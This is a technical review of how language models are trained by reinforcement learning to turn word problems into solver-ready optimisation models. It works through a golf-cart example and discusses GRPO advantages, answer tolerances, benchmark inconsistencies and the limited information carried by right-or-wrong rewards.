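# Training language models to write optimisation models: the limits of rewards based on known answers, and the alternatives

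## From a written problem to a solved model

Optimisation modelling means turning a decision problem in ordinary words into mathematics that a computer can solve. It belongs to operations research, a branch of applied mathematics that organisations use to plan production, run supply chains and manage energy systems. Solvers, programs such as Gurobi, COPT and OR-Tools, largely automate the search for the best solution once the problem is stated precisely. Stating it precisely is harder. In *NL4Opt Competition*, Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe a strenuous back-and-forth in which the person with the problem explains it in the terms of their field, an operations research expert identifies the quantities to decide, the goal and the restrictions, and someone then rewrites the problem in a language a solver can read.

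A competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference aimed to let non-experts use solvers by describing problems in plain language. Researchers have since turned to large language models for this. A modelling system is a language model that reads the problem and writes both the formal model and the code that passes it to a solver. Developers often train these systems by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, rewarding them when the solver's result matches the answer stored with the problem. This method needs many problems with correct stored answers, which are hard to obtain.

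### Four stages and a small example

*Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (Guan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into four stages: the problem in words, the formal model with the reasoning behind it, the solver code, and the result of running that code. Its example is a golf course that must move at least 80 guests in as few carts as possible. A golf cart carries four guests and a pull cart carries one, and at most 60% of the carts may be golf carts.

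Let x be the number of golf carts and y the number of pull carts. The formal model is to minimise x + y subject to 4x + y ≥ 80 and y ≥ 2x/3, with x and y non-negative whole numbers. The constraint y ≥ 2x/3 comes from the 60% rule, x ≤ 0.6(x + y). Subtracting 0.6x from both sides gives 0.4x ≤ 0.6y, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2x/3 ≤ y.

This model is small enough to solve by hand. A fleet of n carts carries one guest per cart, plus three more for every golf cart. Golf carts make up at most 0.6n of the fleet, so n carts carry at most n + 3 × 0.6n = 2.8n guests. Moving 80 guests therefore takes at least 80/2.8 ≈ 28.57 carts, which rounds up to 29. Up to 17 of the 29 can be golf carts, and 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts carry 68 + 12 = 80 guests. The minimum is therefore 29 carts. The Gurobi code that Guan and colleagues print returns the same value.

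Guan and colleagues point out that even when the formulation is sound, the code can leave out a constraint, give a variable the wrong type, mishandle the solver's status or print the wrong number.

### The parts of an optimisation model

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, give the general form of an optimisation model. The problem is to choose z to minimise f(z), subject to g_i(z) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m and h_j(z) = 0 for j = 1, …, p. Here z is the list of decision variables, f is the objective, and the g's and h's are the constraints. An assignment of values that meets every constraint is feasible. In the golf cart problem, 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts are feasible, and so are 80 pull carts and no golf carts, for which f is 80. The solver looks for the feasible assignment with the lowest value of f, and that lowest value is the objective value.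 Maximisation problems fit the same form, since maximising f is the same as minimising −f.

A continuous variable can take any value in its range, such as 3.7 tonnes of flour, while an integer variable can take only whole numbers. With continuous variables, the golf-cart model has its optimum at 17.14 golf carts and 11.43 pull carts, 28.57 in all. Rounding to 17 golf carts and 11 pull carts doesn't work, because they carry only 79 guests, which is too few. The modeller has to declare the variables as integers from the start, even though the problem text doesn't mention whole numbers.

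A model with a linear objective, linear constraints and only continuous variables is a linear program. If all the variables are integers, the model is an integer program, and if only some are, it is a mixed-integer linear program. Nonlinear programs contain products of variables, powers or other nonlinear terms.

Many industrial models use binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1. Xiao and colleagues give an example for power stations, where a planner decides hour by hour which generating units to switch on. A binary variable u is 1 when a unit is on, and the constraint P_min·u ≤ output ≤ P_max·u keeps output between the unit's limits when it is on and at 0 when it is off. Another binary variable must be at least as large as this hour's u minus last hour's u, so it becomes 1 exactly when a unit starts up and the start-up cost is incurred. The problem text mentions only a cost for going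 from off to on, so the modeller has to invent this variable and the inequality to include that cost in the model.

### What the solver returns

A solver returns a status as well as a number. "Optimal" means that it has found a best feasible solution. "Infeasible" means that no assignment meets all the constraints. If the golf course owned only 25 carts, they could carry at most 2.8 × 25 = 70 guests, and the solver would report the problem as infeasible. "Unbounded" means that the objective can improve without end, as it would if the problem were to maximise the number of guests moved with no limit on carts. The objective value is meaningful only when the status is optimal. Guan and colleagues therefore allow the known answer, the result stored with a training problem as correct, to be either a number or a status such as infeasible. Some programs return no status because they crash or run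 too long; the test environment in that work gives each program ten seconds and two gigabytes of memory.

The model that reaches the solver can also go into an LP file, a standard text file that lists the objective, the constraints and the variables. For the golf carts it looks like this:

```
Minimize
 carts: x + y
Subject To
 guests: 4 x + y >= 80
 ratio: 2 x - 3 y <= 0
General
 x y
End
```

"General" declares x and y as integers, and the format assumes that variables are at least zero unless a bound overrides this. In *LLMs for Mathematical Modeling*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had language models write such files directly, then used COPT to solve them. More often the model writes Python code, from which a program can export an LP file. In *OptMATH*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2025) generated more than 600,000 LP files for use in creating training problems. The files ranged from 1,000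 to 25,000 characters, and most were far longer than this one. An LP file is useful because it shows which model the code built, whereas the printed objective value shows only the result of solving it.

### Learning from examples and learning from results

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to imitate written solutions. Lu and colleagues pair each problem text with a target that consists of a formal model followed by solver code. Training lowers the loss −Σ log P(y_t | problem, y_1, …, y_{t−1}), where y_t is the t-th token (a word or a piece of one) of the target, so the language model learns to assign each target token a higher probability. ORLM, an early system of this kind, used a training set expanded from 686 real cases. According to *COOPA* (2026), ORLM's models of about 7 billion parameters could beat the much larger GPT-4 on several test sets.

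Imitation has drawbacks, though. Somebody has to produce the example solutions, and Guan and colleagues argue that examples written for one solver tie the system to that solver's commands. The loss also partly measures the wrong thing. A problem usually has several correct formulations. The 60% rule can be written as 0.4x ≤ 0.6y or as y ≥ 2x/3, but the loss gives credit only for the version in the example. A single wrong inequality sign can also ruin the model but barely change the loss.

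Reinforcement learning needs no example solution. The language model generates a complete attempt, with reasoning, formal model and code, and is updated according to that attempt's score. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the score depends on properties of the finished output rather than on agreement with reference tokens. In the version with verifiable rewards, an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one, so each training example needs only a problem and its answer. This method suits optimisation modelling because, as *PEARL* (2026) observes, nobody can reliably judge a model's correctness from its text alone; errors typically appear only when the code runs.

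The technique became prominent through mathematics. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a large model with rewards for correct final answers and for a required format, and with no example solutions at that stage. The algorithm was group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the language model, to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO takes that estimate from the average score of several attempts at the same problem. Attempt i, with reward r_i, receives the advantage

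A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in the group. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that attempt and a negative one lowers it. Under a right-or-wrong reward every token of an attempt gets the same advantage.

Suppose a modelling system attempts the golf-cart problem eight times (the group size that Guan and colleagues use) and two attempts return the correct answer, 29. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each of the six wrong ones has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

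When advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of 2.65, while four successes get 1 each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards problems on which the attempts hardly differ, and reports a proposal to drop the division. However, the lone success would then get only 0.875, and a rare success on a hard problem may be just what the model should learn from.

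GRPO keeps each update small in two ways. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding relative changes beyond a limit, which Guan and colleagues set at 20% in either direction. It also penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy.

### Measuring success

Correct formulations of the same problem can look very different, which makes them awkward to compare directly. The NL4Opt competition converted each objective and constraint to a standard form and counted mismatches. Most later work instead solves the optimisation model and checks whether its objective value matches the known answer within a small tolerance.

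Three measures recur. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt gives the right result, measured in practice as the share of right results over all problems. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Majority accuracy is the share of problems for which the most common result among several attempts is right. With two correct attempts in eight, the golf-cart problem has a pass@1 of 25%. Four attempts drawn from the eight include a correct one with probability 1 − 15/70, or 79%, and all eight always include one. The most common result is the correct answer, 29, if the six wrong attempts all give different results, but not if three of them give the same wrong number.

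These measures can differ widely. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the pass@1 of the model in *DeepSeek-R1* rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and voting among 16 attempts raised the final figure to 86.7%. A method that improves one measure may not improve the others by as much, so it matters which one a study reports.

Five test sets supply most of the figures for optimisation modelling:

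- NL4OPT comes from the competition. Ramamonjison and colleagues collected 1,101 short linear programming word problems from six fields, including sales, investment and transportation, and kept 289 of them for testing.
- MAMO, by Huang and colleagues, contains 652 EasyLP problems at high-school level and 211 ComplexLP problems at undergraduate level, besides 346 problems on differential equations that work on optimisation leaves aside.
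- IndustryOR has 100 practical problems from 13 industries, in five categories and at three levels of difficulty, as *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) describes it.
- OptMATH-Bench is the test set of Lu and colleagues, who picked it from problems on which their own system had failed to reproduce the stored value. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) counts 166 problems in it, with long texts and complicated constraints.
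- OptiBench is the name of two unrelated sets. One has 605 problems, some of them nonlinear and some with data in tables; the other has 816 and keeps the numbers apart from the problem text.

The names EasyLP and ComplexLP are a little misleading, because many of the problems in both benchmarks are not pure linear programs. By Lu and colleagues' count, fewer than 1% of the EasyLP problems are, and nearly all the rest need integer variables. Linear programs make up 62% of ComplexLP. About two-thirds of the problems in OptMATH-Bench are mixed-integer.

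Benchmark sizes also vary between studies because researchers have found many faulty problems and answers and have removed or corrected them in different ways. *Beyond Verified Answers* tests on 203 of the 211 ComplexLP problems. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) keeps only 111 of them, and 213 problems from NL4OPT. Two scores on "MAMO" may therefore be based on rather different sets of problems.

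### Who checks the model

The people with the most to gain from a modelling system are often the least able to check its work. In a survey of Gurobi users that Xiao and colleagues cite, 81% held advanced degrees, and nearly half had specialised in operations research. Staff with that training can read a formulation and notice a missing constraint, but a firm without them has to rely on the solver's plan, its objective value and the status "optimal". That status means only that the plan is the best one for the model the solver received. The solver still reports "optimal" if the model leaves out a safety stock or a limit on working hours.

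Crashes are easier to deal with than wrong models that run, because crashes are visible. LLMOPT, another trained system, corrects its own output in up to 12 rounds, using error messages and solver logs. *COOPA* points out that models which run properly but are mathematically wrong can go uncorrected through all 12 rounds, because the logs don't show the error. Much of the protection against such models therefore has to come from training. If training rewarded wrong models that ran well, the firm would have little chance of noticing the error before it acted on the plan.

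## What an outcome reward measures, and what it achieves

An outcome reward scores a whole attempt only by whether its final result matches the known answer. OMSO, the system behind the golf-cart example, uses this reward in a nearly pure form. An earlier version of its paper, *Execution-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Optimization Modeling* (Guan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), called the system EVOM.

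### The two parts of the score

Each attempt must contain one block of reasoning followed by one block of code, with an opening and a closing tag around each. The total reward is

R = r_format + r_answer.

The format term depends only on the text. Each of the four tags earns 0.125 if it appears exactly once, and the right order and closure of the blocks earn another 0.5, so a well-formed response gets 1. The answer term depends on what happens when the code runs. The test environment records whether the program finished without an error, the solver's status, the objective value and the log. The answer term is 1 in two cases:

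- The known answer is a number, the code ran, the solver's status is one that comes with a valid objective value (such as "optimal"), and that value is close enough to the known answer.
- The known answer is a status such as "infeasible", the code ran, and the solver returned that status.

In all other cases the score is 0. The value v is "close enough" to the known answer a if either |v − a| or |v − a|/|a| is below 0.0001. The log, including the reasoning and the formal model written out in it, has no effect on the score.

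GRPO compares attempts only within their group, so the format term has no effect once every response in the group is well formed. If two of eight well-formed attempts at the golf-cart problem are correct, the rewards are 2 for those two and 1 for the other six, and the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58. The term changes the advantages when responses differ in form. Suppose that all eight attempts return wrong values and one also lacks a closing tag. Seven attempts score 1 and the eighth scores 0.375, which gives the seven an advantage of 0.38 each and the eighth −2.65. The update then makes seven wrong optimisation models slightly more likely because their format was correct. This phase is short. Guan and colleagues found that the format reward levelled off early in training, while the answer reward rose slowly.

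*PEARL* likewise adds a format term to its 1 point for a matching objective value. *MiniOpt* (Zhao, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 points for a matching value, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for code that fails to run. It also gives up to 1 point for including five headings (sets, parameters, variables, objective and constraints) in the reasoning, regardless of what is written under them.

### One round of training

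OMSO's training repeats the same loop:

1. Draw 64 problems with their known answers, and name a solver in each prompt.
2. Generate eight attempts at each problem, 512 in all.
3. Extract the code from each attempt and run it in an isolated environment.
4. Score the attempts and compute each one's advantage within its group of eight.
5. Update the language model, then start again with the updated version.

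The prompt names the solver and gives a fixed sentence in which the program must print its result. It contains no sample code, so the model has to work out the solver's commands from what it already knows and from trial and error. The 3,000 training problems come from ORLM, which built them for training by imitation. One pass through them takes about 47 rounds and 24,000 attempts.

Guan and colleagues ran the programs in ORLM's worked solutions to get the known answers, then discarded the solutions before training. So outcome training on this dataset still depended on worked solutions.

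The reward also changes the reasoning, although nothing scores it directly. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so reasoning that tends to come before correct results probably becomes more likely along with the code. During training, the reasoning grew longer and the code shorter. When Guan and colleagues removed the reasoning block, accuracy dropped sharply on most test sets, especially IndustryOR and MAMO ComplexLP, but rose slightly on the simpler EasyLP. The choice of algorithm mattered much less. DAPO, a variant of GRPO without the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, gave nearly the same results.

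### What the solver proves

Researchers often call these rewards "solver-verified", which suggests more checking than takes place. Suppose an attempt at the golf-cart problem leaves out the 60% rule. The solver then minimises x + y subject only to 4x + y ≥ 80, and returns 20 golf carts, an objective value of 20 and the status "optimal". This answer is optimal for the incomplete model, because no fleet of fewer than 20 carts can move 80 guests.

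The scorer detects the mistake only by comparing 20 with the stored answer, 29, so the check is only as reliable as the stored answer. If the dataset wrongly listed 20, the attempt without the 60% rule would earn the point and a correct attempt would earn nothing. No step checks the constraints against the problem text.

*Solver-Informed RL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares the solver to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The comparison is only partly right, because Lean checks a proof of a theorem that somebody has already stated formally, whereas in optimisation modelling the language model has to write the formal statement.

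Strong language models also make errors that the solver's status doesn't show. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, ran 6,171 programs that 11 recent general-purpose models had written for 561 tasks. Of these, 4,602 ended with the status "optimal", but 338 of them (7.3%) returned the wrong value. This count leaves out any incorrect optimisation model that happened to return the right value.

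*OptArgus* (2026) puts the limitation in a formula. It writes the comparison as

V(P, M, S) = 1 if f(S) = f(S*), and 0 otherwise,

where P is the problem text, M the formal model, S the generated program, S* a certified reference program and f the objective value that a program reports. P and M are arguments of the function, yet the condition uses neither. Comparing only the final number is a habit from mathematical word problems, as Xiao and colleagues explain, and there the number was all that the language model produced.

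The status condition in OMSO's reward adds a modest safeguard. The scorer in *PEARL* does not separately check that the solver finished at an optimum, so a run that stopped early with a feasible plan not proven optimal could earn the point if its value matched the known answer.

### How close counts as correct

Solvers calculate with limited precision, so a scorer has to accept answers within some tolerance of the correct value. The size of that tolerance can change a system's score a good deal. OMSO's reward allows a difference of 0.01%, but its main evaluation follows ORLM's and allows 5%. If the correct value is 29, a 5% tolerance accepts anything from 27.55 to 30.45. The golf-cart model with continuous variables has an optimum of 28.57, which is 1.5% too low. It would receive no reward for its answer in training but would count as correct in the main evaluation.

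Guan and colleagues also report results at the stricter tolerance. The table gives the percentage of problems that their system solved after training with each solver.

| Test set | Gurobi, 5% | Gurobi, 0.01% | OR-Tools, 5% | OR-Tools, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptiBench | 62.95 | 58.30 | 52.49 | 31.56 |
| NL4OPT | 84.08 | 76.32 | 77.14 | 44.48 |
| MAMO EasyLP | 88.19 | 87.42 | 82.82 | 72.08 |
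| MAMO ComplexLP | 34.28 | 29.85 | 16.11 | 2.36 |
| IndustryOR | 31.00 | 23.00 | 31.00 | 26.00 |

The average falls from 60.1% to 55.0% with Gurobi and from 51.9% to 35.3% with OR-Tools. With OR-Tools, about a third of the NL4OPT results were close to the known answer but wrong. Guan and colleagues point to variable types as a main cause, because a program that fails to declare integer variables as integers often produces a result close to the true optimum.

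SIRL, the system of Chen and colleagues, has to come within one part in a million of the known answer, or 0.000029 on an answer of 29. Its score of 33% on IndustryOR is not directly comparable with OMSO's 31%, which was measured at a looser tolerance and fell to 23% at one still a hundred times looser than SIRL's. The scores would not be directly comparable even at the same tolerance, because Chen and colleagues corrected some of the test problems and ignore errors in variable type, arguing that quantities such as time can reasonably be whole or fractional.

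There is no standard rule for deciding whether an answer matches the known one. Huang and colleagues allow an error of 0.01% on MAMO and also accept a difference in the last digits of the answer, while Zhao and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.1. Results for two systems are comparable only if one team has run both under the same rule.

### Outcome training against imitation

Guan and colleagues made the comparison that matters most here, between imitation and outcome reward. They trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ORLM's problems, once by imitating the full worked solutions, as ORLM does, and once by outcome reward. At the 5% tolerance, the model trained by outcome reward, OMSO, averaged 60.48% over five test sets, and the model trained by imitation averaged 59.38%.

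The outcome-trained and imitation-trained models are nearly tied. In the EVOM version of the paper, the outcome-trained model averages 60.10%. It leads on OptiBench (62.95% against 60.96%) and on IndustryOR (31% against 27%, a difference of four problems), while the imitation-trained model leads by up to 1.4 points on the other three sets. This is a strong result for the outcome reward, because it used one number per problem where imitation used a complete formulation and program. If answers are cheaper to obtain than worked solutions, the same accuracy costs less. Both models scored well below DeepSeek-R1, a far larger general model that averaged 73.73% on these sets without special training.

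It is harder to say how much the reward adds to the base model. In the EVOM version, the base model averages 42.33%, which would make the gain about 18 points. In the current version, the same model averages about 56.6% when the prompt asks it to reason first, and the gain shrinks to about four points. The older baseline is also inconsistent, with the base model solving 65.95% of EasyLP at the 5% tolerance but 82.82% at 0.01%. A stricter tolerance cannot make wrong answers right, so the two figures must come from different runs or prompts. Much of the apparent gain was therefore probably reasoning and tidy output that a better prompt could also have produced.

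Experiments by Zhao and colleagues also support the outcome reward. After a short phase of imitation and no reinforcement learning, their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 27.24% over eight test sets. Reinforcement learning on the final answer alone raised the average to 57.96%, and adding the format and heading scores to the reward raised it to 59.65%. Nearly all of the improvement came with the final-answer signal, although the extra scores raised accuracy on ComplexLP from 38.86% to 47.39%. The low starting point calls for the same caution as OMSO's, because the imitation phase had not taught the model to reason before writing code.

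Smaller models can gain more, though very small ones may gain nothing. In Guan and colleagues' tests, outcome training raised a 3-billion-parameter model from an average of 29.4% to 51.3%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 28.2% to 43.5%. A 0.5-billion-parameter model solved nothing before or after training. The reward can make correct attempts more frequent, but only if the model already produces some.

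### Changing the solver

The outcome reward has its clearest advantage when a user switches to another solver. Guan and colleagues took both Gurobi-trained models, put "OR-Tools" in the prompt and ran the resulting code with OR-Tools, without further training. On MAMO EasyLP, the imitation-trained model fell to 0.00%, while OMSO scored 84.81%. On NL4OPT, they scored 4.89% and 77.55% respectively. The untrained base model scored 53.83% on MAMO EasyLP and 59.18% on NL4OPT, so imitation made the model much worse at using OR-Tools.

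The EVOM version reports the figures inconsistently. It gives the same OR-Tools scores for a model that had a second stage of training on OR-Tools, and 81.59% on EasyLP for one trained only on Gurobi. This inconsistency hardly matters because the contrast with ORLM is so large.

The imitator may still have known how to formulate problems when it scored zero, because a sound formulation scores zero if the code around it fails. Its result is an example of the dependence on one solver's commands that Guan and colleagues warn of. OMSO probably stayed flexible because the outcome reward never favours a particular way of writing the program. It could also learn both solvers at once. A single model trained on Gurobi and OR-Tools together did about as well with each as the models trained on one alone.

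This flexibility has a limit. The base model scored 0 with COPT, a commercial solver that appears less often in the text from which language models learn. When no attempt succeeds, the answer term is 0 for all of them, so it gives reinforcement learning no way to favour one attempt over another. Guan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o translate Gurobi programs into COPT code using COPT's documentation, and kept only translations that reproduced the known answer. Training the model to imitate 100 of these examples raised its average score to about 56.8%, and reinforcement learning then added about four points.

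In a separate test with Gurobi, Guan and colleagues varied the number of worked examples from 60 to 3,000 before starting reinforcement learning. Beyond a certain number, adding examples made the reinforcement learning less effective. The language models copied ways of declaring variables that didn't suit the new problem, wrote longer programs with more room for mistakes, and tried complicated constraints that made more of their optimisation models infeasible. Guan and colleagues suspect that heavy imitation leaves attempts too similar for trial and error to find anything better.

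### Which errors the reward removes

A rise in accuracy doesn't show what the model has learnt to do better. To find out, Guan and colleagues had people classify the system's output on 516 OptiBench problems before and after training, with these results:

| Type of error | Before | After | Change in number of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables (type or bounds) | 6.59% | 0.78% | −30 |
| Implementation (code and solver commands) | 10.85% | 7.17% | −19 |
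| Constraints | 18.02% | 16.09% | −10 |
| Objective | 12.98% | 12.60% | −2 |
| Fully correct | 51.55% | 63.37% | +61 |

Training produced 61 more correct solutions. Of these, 49 came from a reduction in variable and implementation errors, and only 12 from a reduction in constraint and objective errors. Constraint and objective errors made up 64% of all errors before training and 78% afterwards.

Guan and colleagues explain that running a program exposes syntax and type errors directly, while errors of meaning require logical reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model never sees an error message during training. A crash, a continuous variable that should have been an integer and a missing constraint all lead to an answer score of 0.

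A more likely reason is that some corrections carry over from one problem to the next. A model that learns to declare carts, workers and machines as integers can do the same in hundreds of training problems, and it can reuse the correct Gurobi command for adding a constraint just as widely. The strict training tolerance also helps, because a result of 28.57 gets no point when the answer is 29. Constraints are more specific to each problem. Learning to include the 60% rule for golf carts does little to prepare a model for a rule about rest periods between shifts, and a score of 0 doesn't show which rule it missed.

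ORLM, which was trained to imitate worked solutions, wrote correct constraints more often than the outcome-trained model but correct objectives less often. In a second blind assessment of OptiBench solutions, two mathematics graduate students judged the constraints in the code to be correct for 58.3% of problems with the base model, 59.7% after outcome training and 78.7% with ORLM. They judged the objectives correct for 87.8% of problems after outcome training and 78.7% with ORLM. Models seem to learn something about constraints from worked solutions that they barely learn from the outcome reward. Even with better constraints, ORLM's final accuracy on OptiBench was no higher.

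The two assessments can't have used the same standard. In one, 63.37% of solutions were fully correct after training, but in the other only 59.7% had correct constraints, which a fully correct solution must have. The changes measured within each assessment are therefore safer to rely on than the percentages themselves.

The students also graded the formulation in the reasoning block, which the reward ignores. Its constraints were correct and complete for only 26.4% of problems after outcome training, compared with 24.6% for the base model. Part of the gap between text and code may be harmless, because Gurobi variables are non-negative by default, even when the text omits that constraint. But a reviewer who doesn't program would naturally read the written formulation, which is less reliable than the code.

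## How little a right-or-wrong score tells the model

The answer score is 0 for every failed attempt, whatever went wrong. Here are four faulty versions of the golf-cart model, whose correct answer is 29:

| Fault | Result | Answer score | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60% rule is missing | 20 | 0 | Add a constraint |
| Golf carts may be at most 60% of the pull carts, instead of 60% of all carts | 38 | 0 | Change x ≤ 0.6y to x ≤ 0.6(x + y) |
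| All variables are continuous | 28.57 | 0 | Declare them as integers |
| The code misspells a solver command | Crash | 0 | Fix the command |

The 38 in the second row comes from 14 golf carts and 24 pull carts, which carry exactly 80 guests. The test environment receives four different results, and a person reading them could guess at some of the causes, but the reward records only that none of them is 29. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) makes the same criticism of training on programming tasks, where a pass-or-fail reward doesn't show where a program went wrong or why.

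### At most one bit per attempt

Information theory measures in bits how much a result reduces uncertainty. The outcome of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its right-or-wrong score carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A right-or-wrong score carries on average 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and only 0.14 bits at 2%, where failure is almost certain in advance. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) that k attempts at a problem carry at most k times this amount. Eight attempts at a problem with a 2% success rate therefore carry at most about 1.1 bits.

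The totals for whole training runs are small too. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which a language model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. Each attempt supplies at most one bit, so the total is at most about 320,000 bits. By the same count, the 24,000 attempts in one pass through OMSO's training problems supply at most 24,000 bits from scoring the answers, or 3,000 bytes, the size of a short LP file. Imitation provides a target for every token, and Thinking Machines estimate that it supplies about a thousand times more information per token when attempts run to thousands of tokens.

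But much of the information in a worked solution is useless, such as variable names, comments and turns of phrase, and the training signal does not distinguish them from the constraint that matters. Morris and colleagues tested how much a model needs to absorb by letting training adjust only 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a 7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%, while training it to imitate worked solutions raised it to 83%.

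The one-bit limit is real, but it doesn't by itself make outcome rewards weak. OMSO's near tie with imitation also suggests this. A few bits may be enough to bring out a skill that the model almost has, and Morris and colleagues note that their base model may have seen similar problems before. It is much less clear that so little information could teach a modelling technique that the model has never used.

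### The same credit for every token

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that GRPO gives each attempt one advantage and applies it to every token. The attempt that leaves out the 60% rule has the correct variables, objective and constraint on guests, but if other attempts in the group succeed, the update makes all of these less likely. The mistake is an omission, so there is no wrong line of code to penalise.

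The push isn't exactly the same for every token. *Rewards as Labels* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also depends on the ratio between the token's new and old probabilities, which reflects how far the probability has already moved, not whether the token was right. In the paper's measurements, though, over 99% of tokens fell into ranges where the average weight was within 3% of 1.

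In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge individual steps in solutions to 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without showing it whether the final answer was right. It judged 51.5% of the steps in failed solutions to be correct, and the penalty for a wrong answer falls on those steps too. In successful solutions, 6.6% of the steps were wrong but were still rewarded.

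The share of correct work is probably higher in optimisation modelling. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective*, which describes a training method called MIND, defines an error ratio as the share of a model's variables, constraints and objectives that are wrong. The golf-cart model has two variables, one objective and two constraints, so leaving out the 60% rule gives a ratio of 1/5. The ratio averaged 0.33 across 100 wrong models from a 7-billion-parameter system, and 0.29 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. A language model judged the errors here too, so the figures are approximate.

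This is probably because an error in one part of an optimisation model doesn't spread to the others. A mistake early in a mathematical derivation tends to spoil every later line, whereas a misread ratio doesn't affect the constraint on guests. An outcome reward penalises every part of a failed optimisation model, including the two-thirds that is typically correct.

Some tokens also affect the result more than others. Yu and colleagues took 2,460 problems that a trained model had solved and randomly replaced 5% of the tokens in each solution. Accuracy fell more than 3.5 times as far when they replaced the tokens generated with the least confidence as when they replaced those generated with the most. A few decisions therefore determine the result, but GRPO gives them no more credit than the lines that follow from them.

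### Groups with no answer signal

Suppose that the attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p. All G attempts in a group succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

For groups of eight this gives:

| Success rate | All fail | All succeed | Mixed |
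|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85.1% | 0.0% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| 25% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 98% | 0.0% | 85.1% | 14.9% |

When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every answer score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the update then contains only the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, if the method uses such a penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) observed this on 190 MATH problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. Training on them mostly kept the model from changing.

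Mixed groups also vary in how strong a training signal they give. The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 8 when four attempts succeed, 6.9 when two do and 5.3 when only one does. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves more generally that the largest possible update grows in proportion to the spread of rewards in the group, which is greatest when half the attempts are right.

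The formula applies to one problem at a time, so an average success rate can mislead. A system that averages 50% might solve half its problems 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Only 15% of its groups would then be mixed, compared with 99% if it solved every problem half the time. Real training sets seem to be rather like this. Yu and colleagues logged 16,882 groups of eight during a run on MATH and found that in 58.8% of them all eight rewards were the same. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training, perhaps because the model had come to solve more of the problems every time. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) counted only complete failures and found them on more than 35% of problems, in runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

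Nobody seems to have published such a count for optimisation modelling, but test scores allow a rough estimate. Before training, MIND's 7-billion-parameter base model solved 3.0% of the problems in OptMATH-Bench. If each problem had a 3% success rate, 22% of groups of eight attempts would contain a correct one. The real share is probably lower, because successes tend to concentrate on a few easier problems.

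### Gradients that don't come from the answer

A failed group can still change the model if the reward depends on something besides the answer. Suppose eight attempts at the golf-cart problem contain two copies of each fault in the first table, and one of the crashing attempts also lacks a closing tag. Under OMSO's format reward, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each. The update reinforces those seven equally, including those that omit the 60% rule, misread it or use continuous variables, so the model learns only to close the tag.

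GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse because it cancels the scale of the reward differences. The missing tag lowers the reward by 0.625 points, but a reduction of 0.01 would produce the same advantages. A single formatting slip in a failed group therefore moves the model as strongly as a single correct answer does in a well-formed group. Once the model has learnt the format, failed groups give no gradient from either part of the reward.

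Partial credit for near misses does carry some information about the answer. MIND's reward for a result v and known answer a is

R = 0.2 × (1 − |v − a| / max(|v|, |a|)) + 0.8 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0).

The golf-cart model with continuous variables now scores 0.197, the one with the misread ratio 0.153 and the one with no ratio 0.138. The continuous version sensibly comes first, but the order of the other two is a coincidence of the numbers in the problem, because both get the same single constraint wrong. In MIND's experiments, weights of 0.2 and 0.4 on closeness did better on most test sets than a pure right-or-wrong score, and also better than a weight of 0.6.

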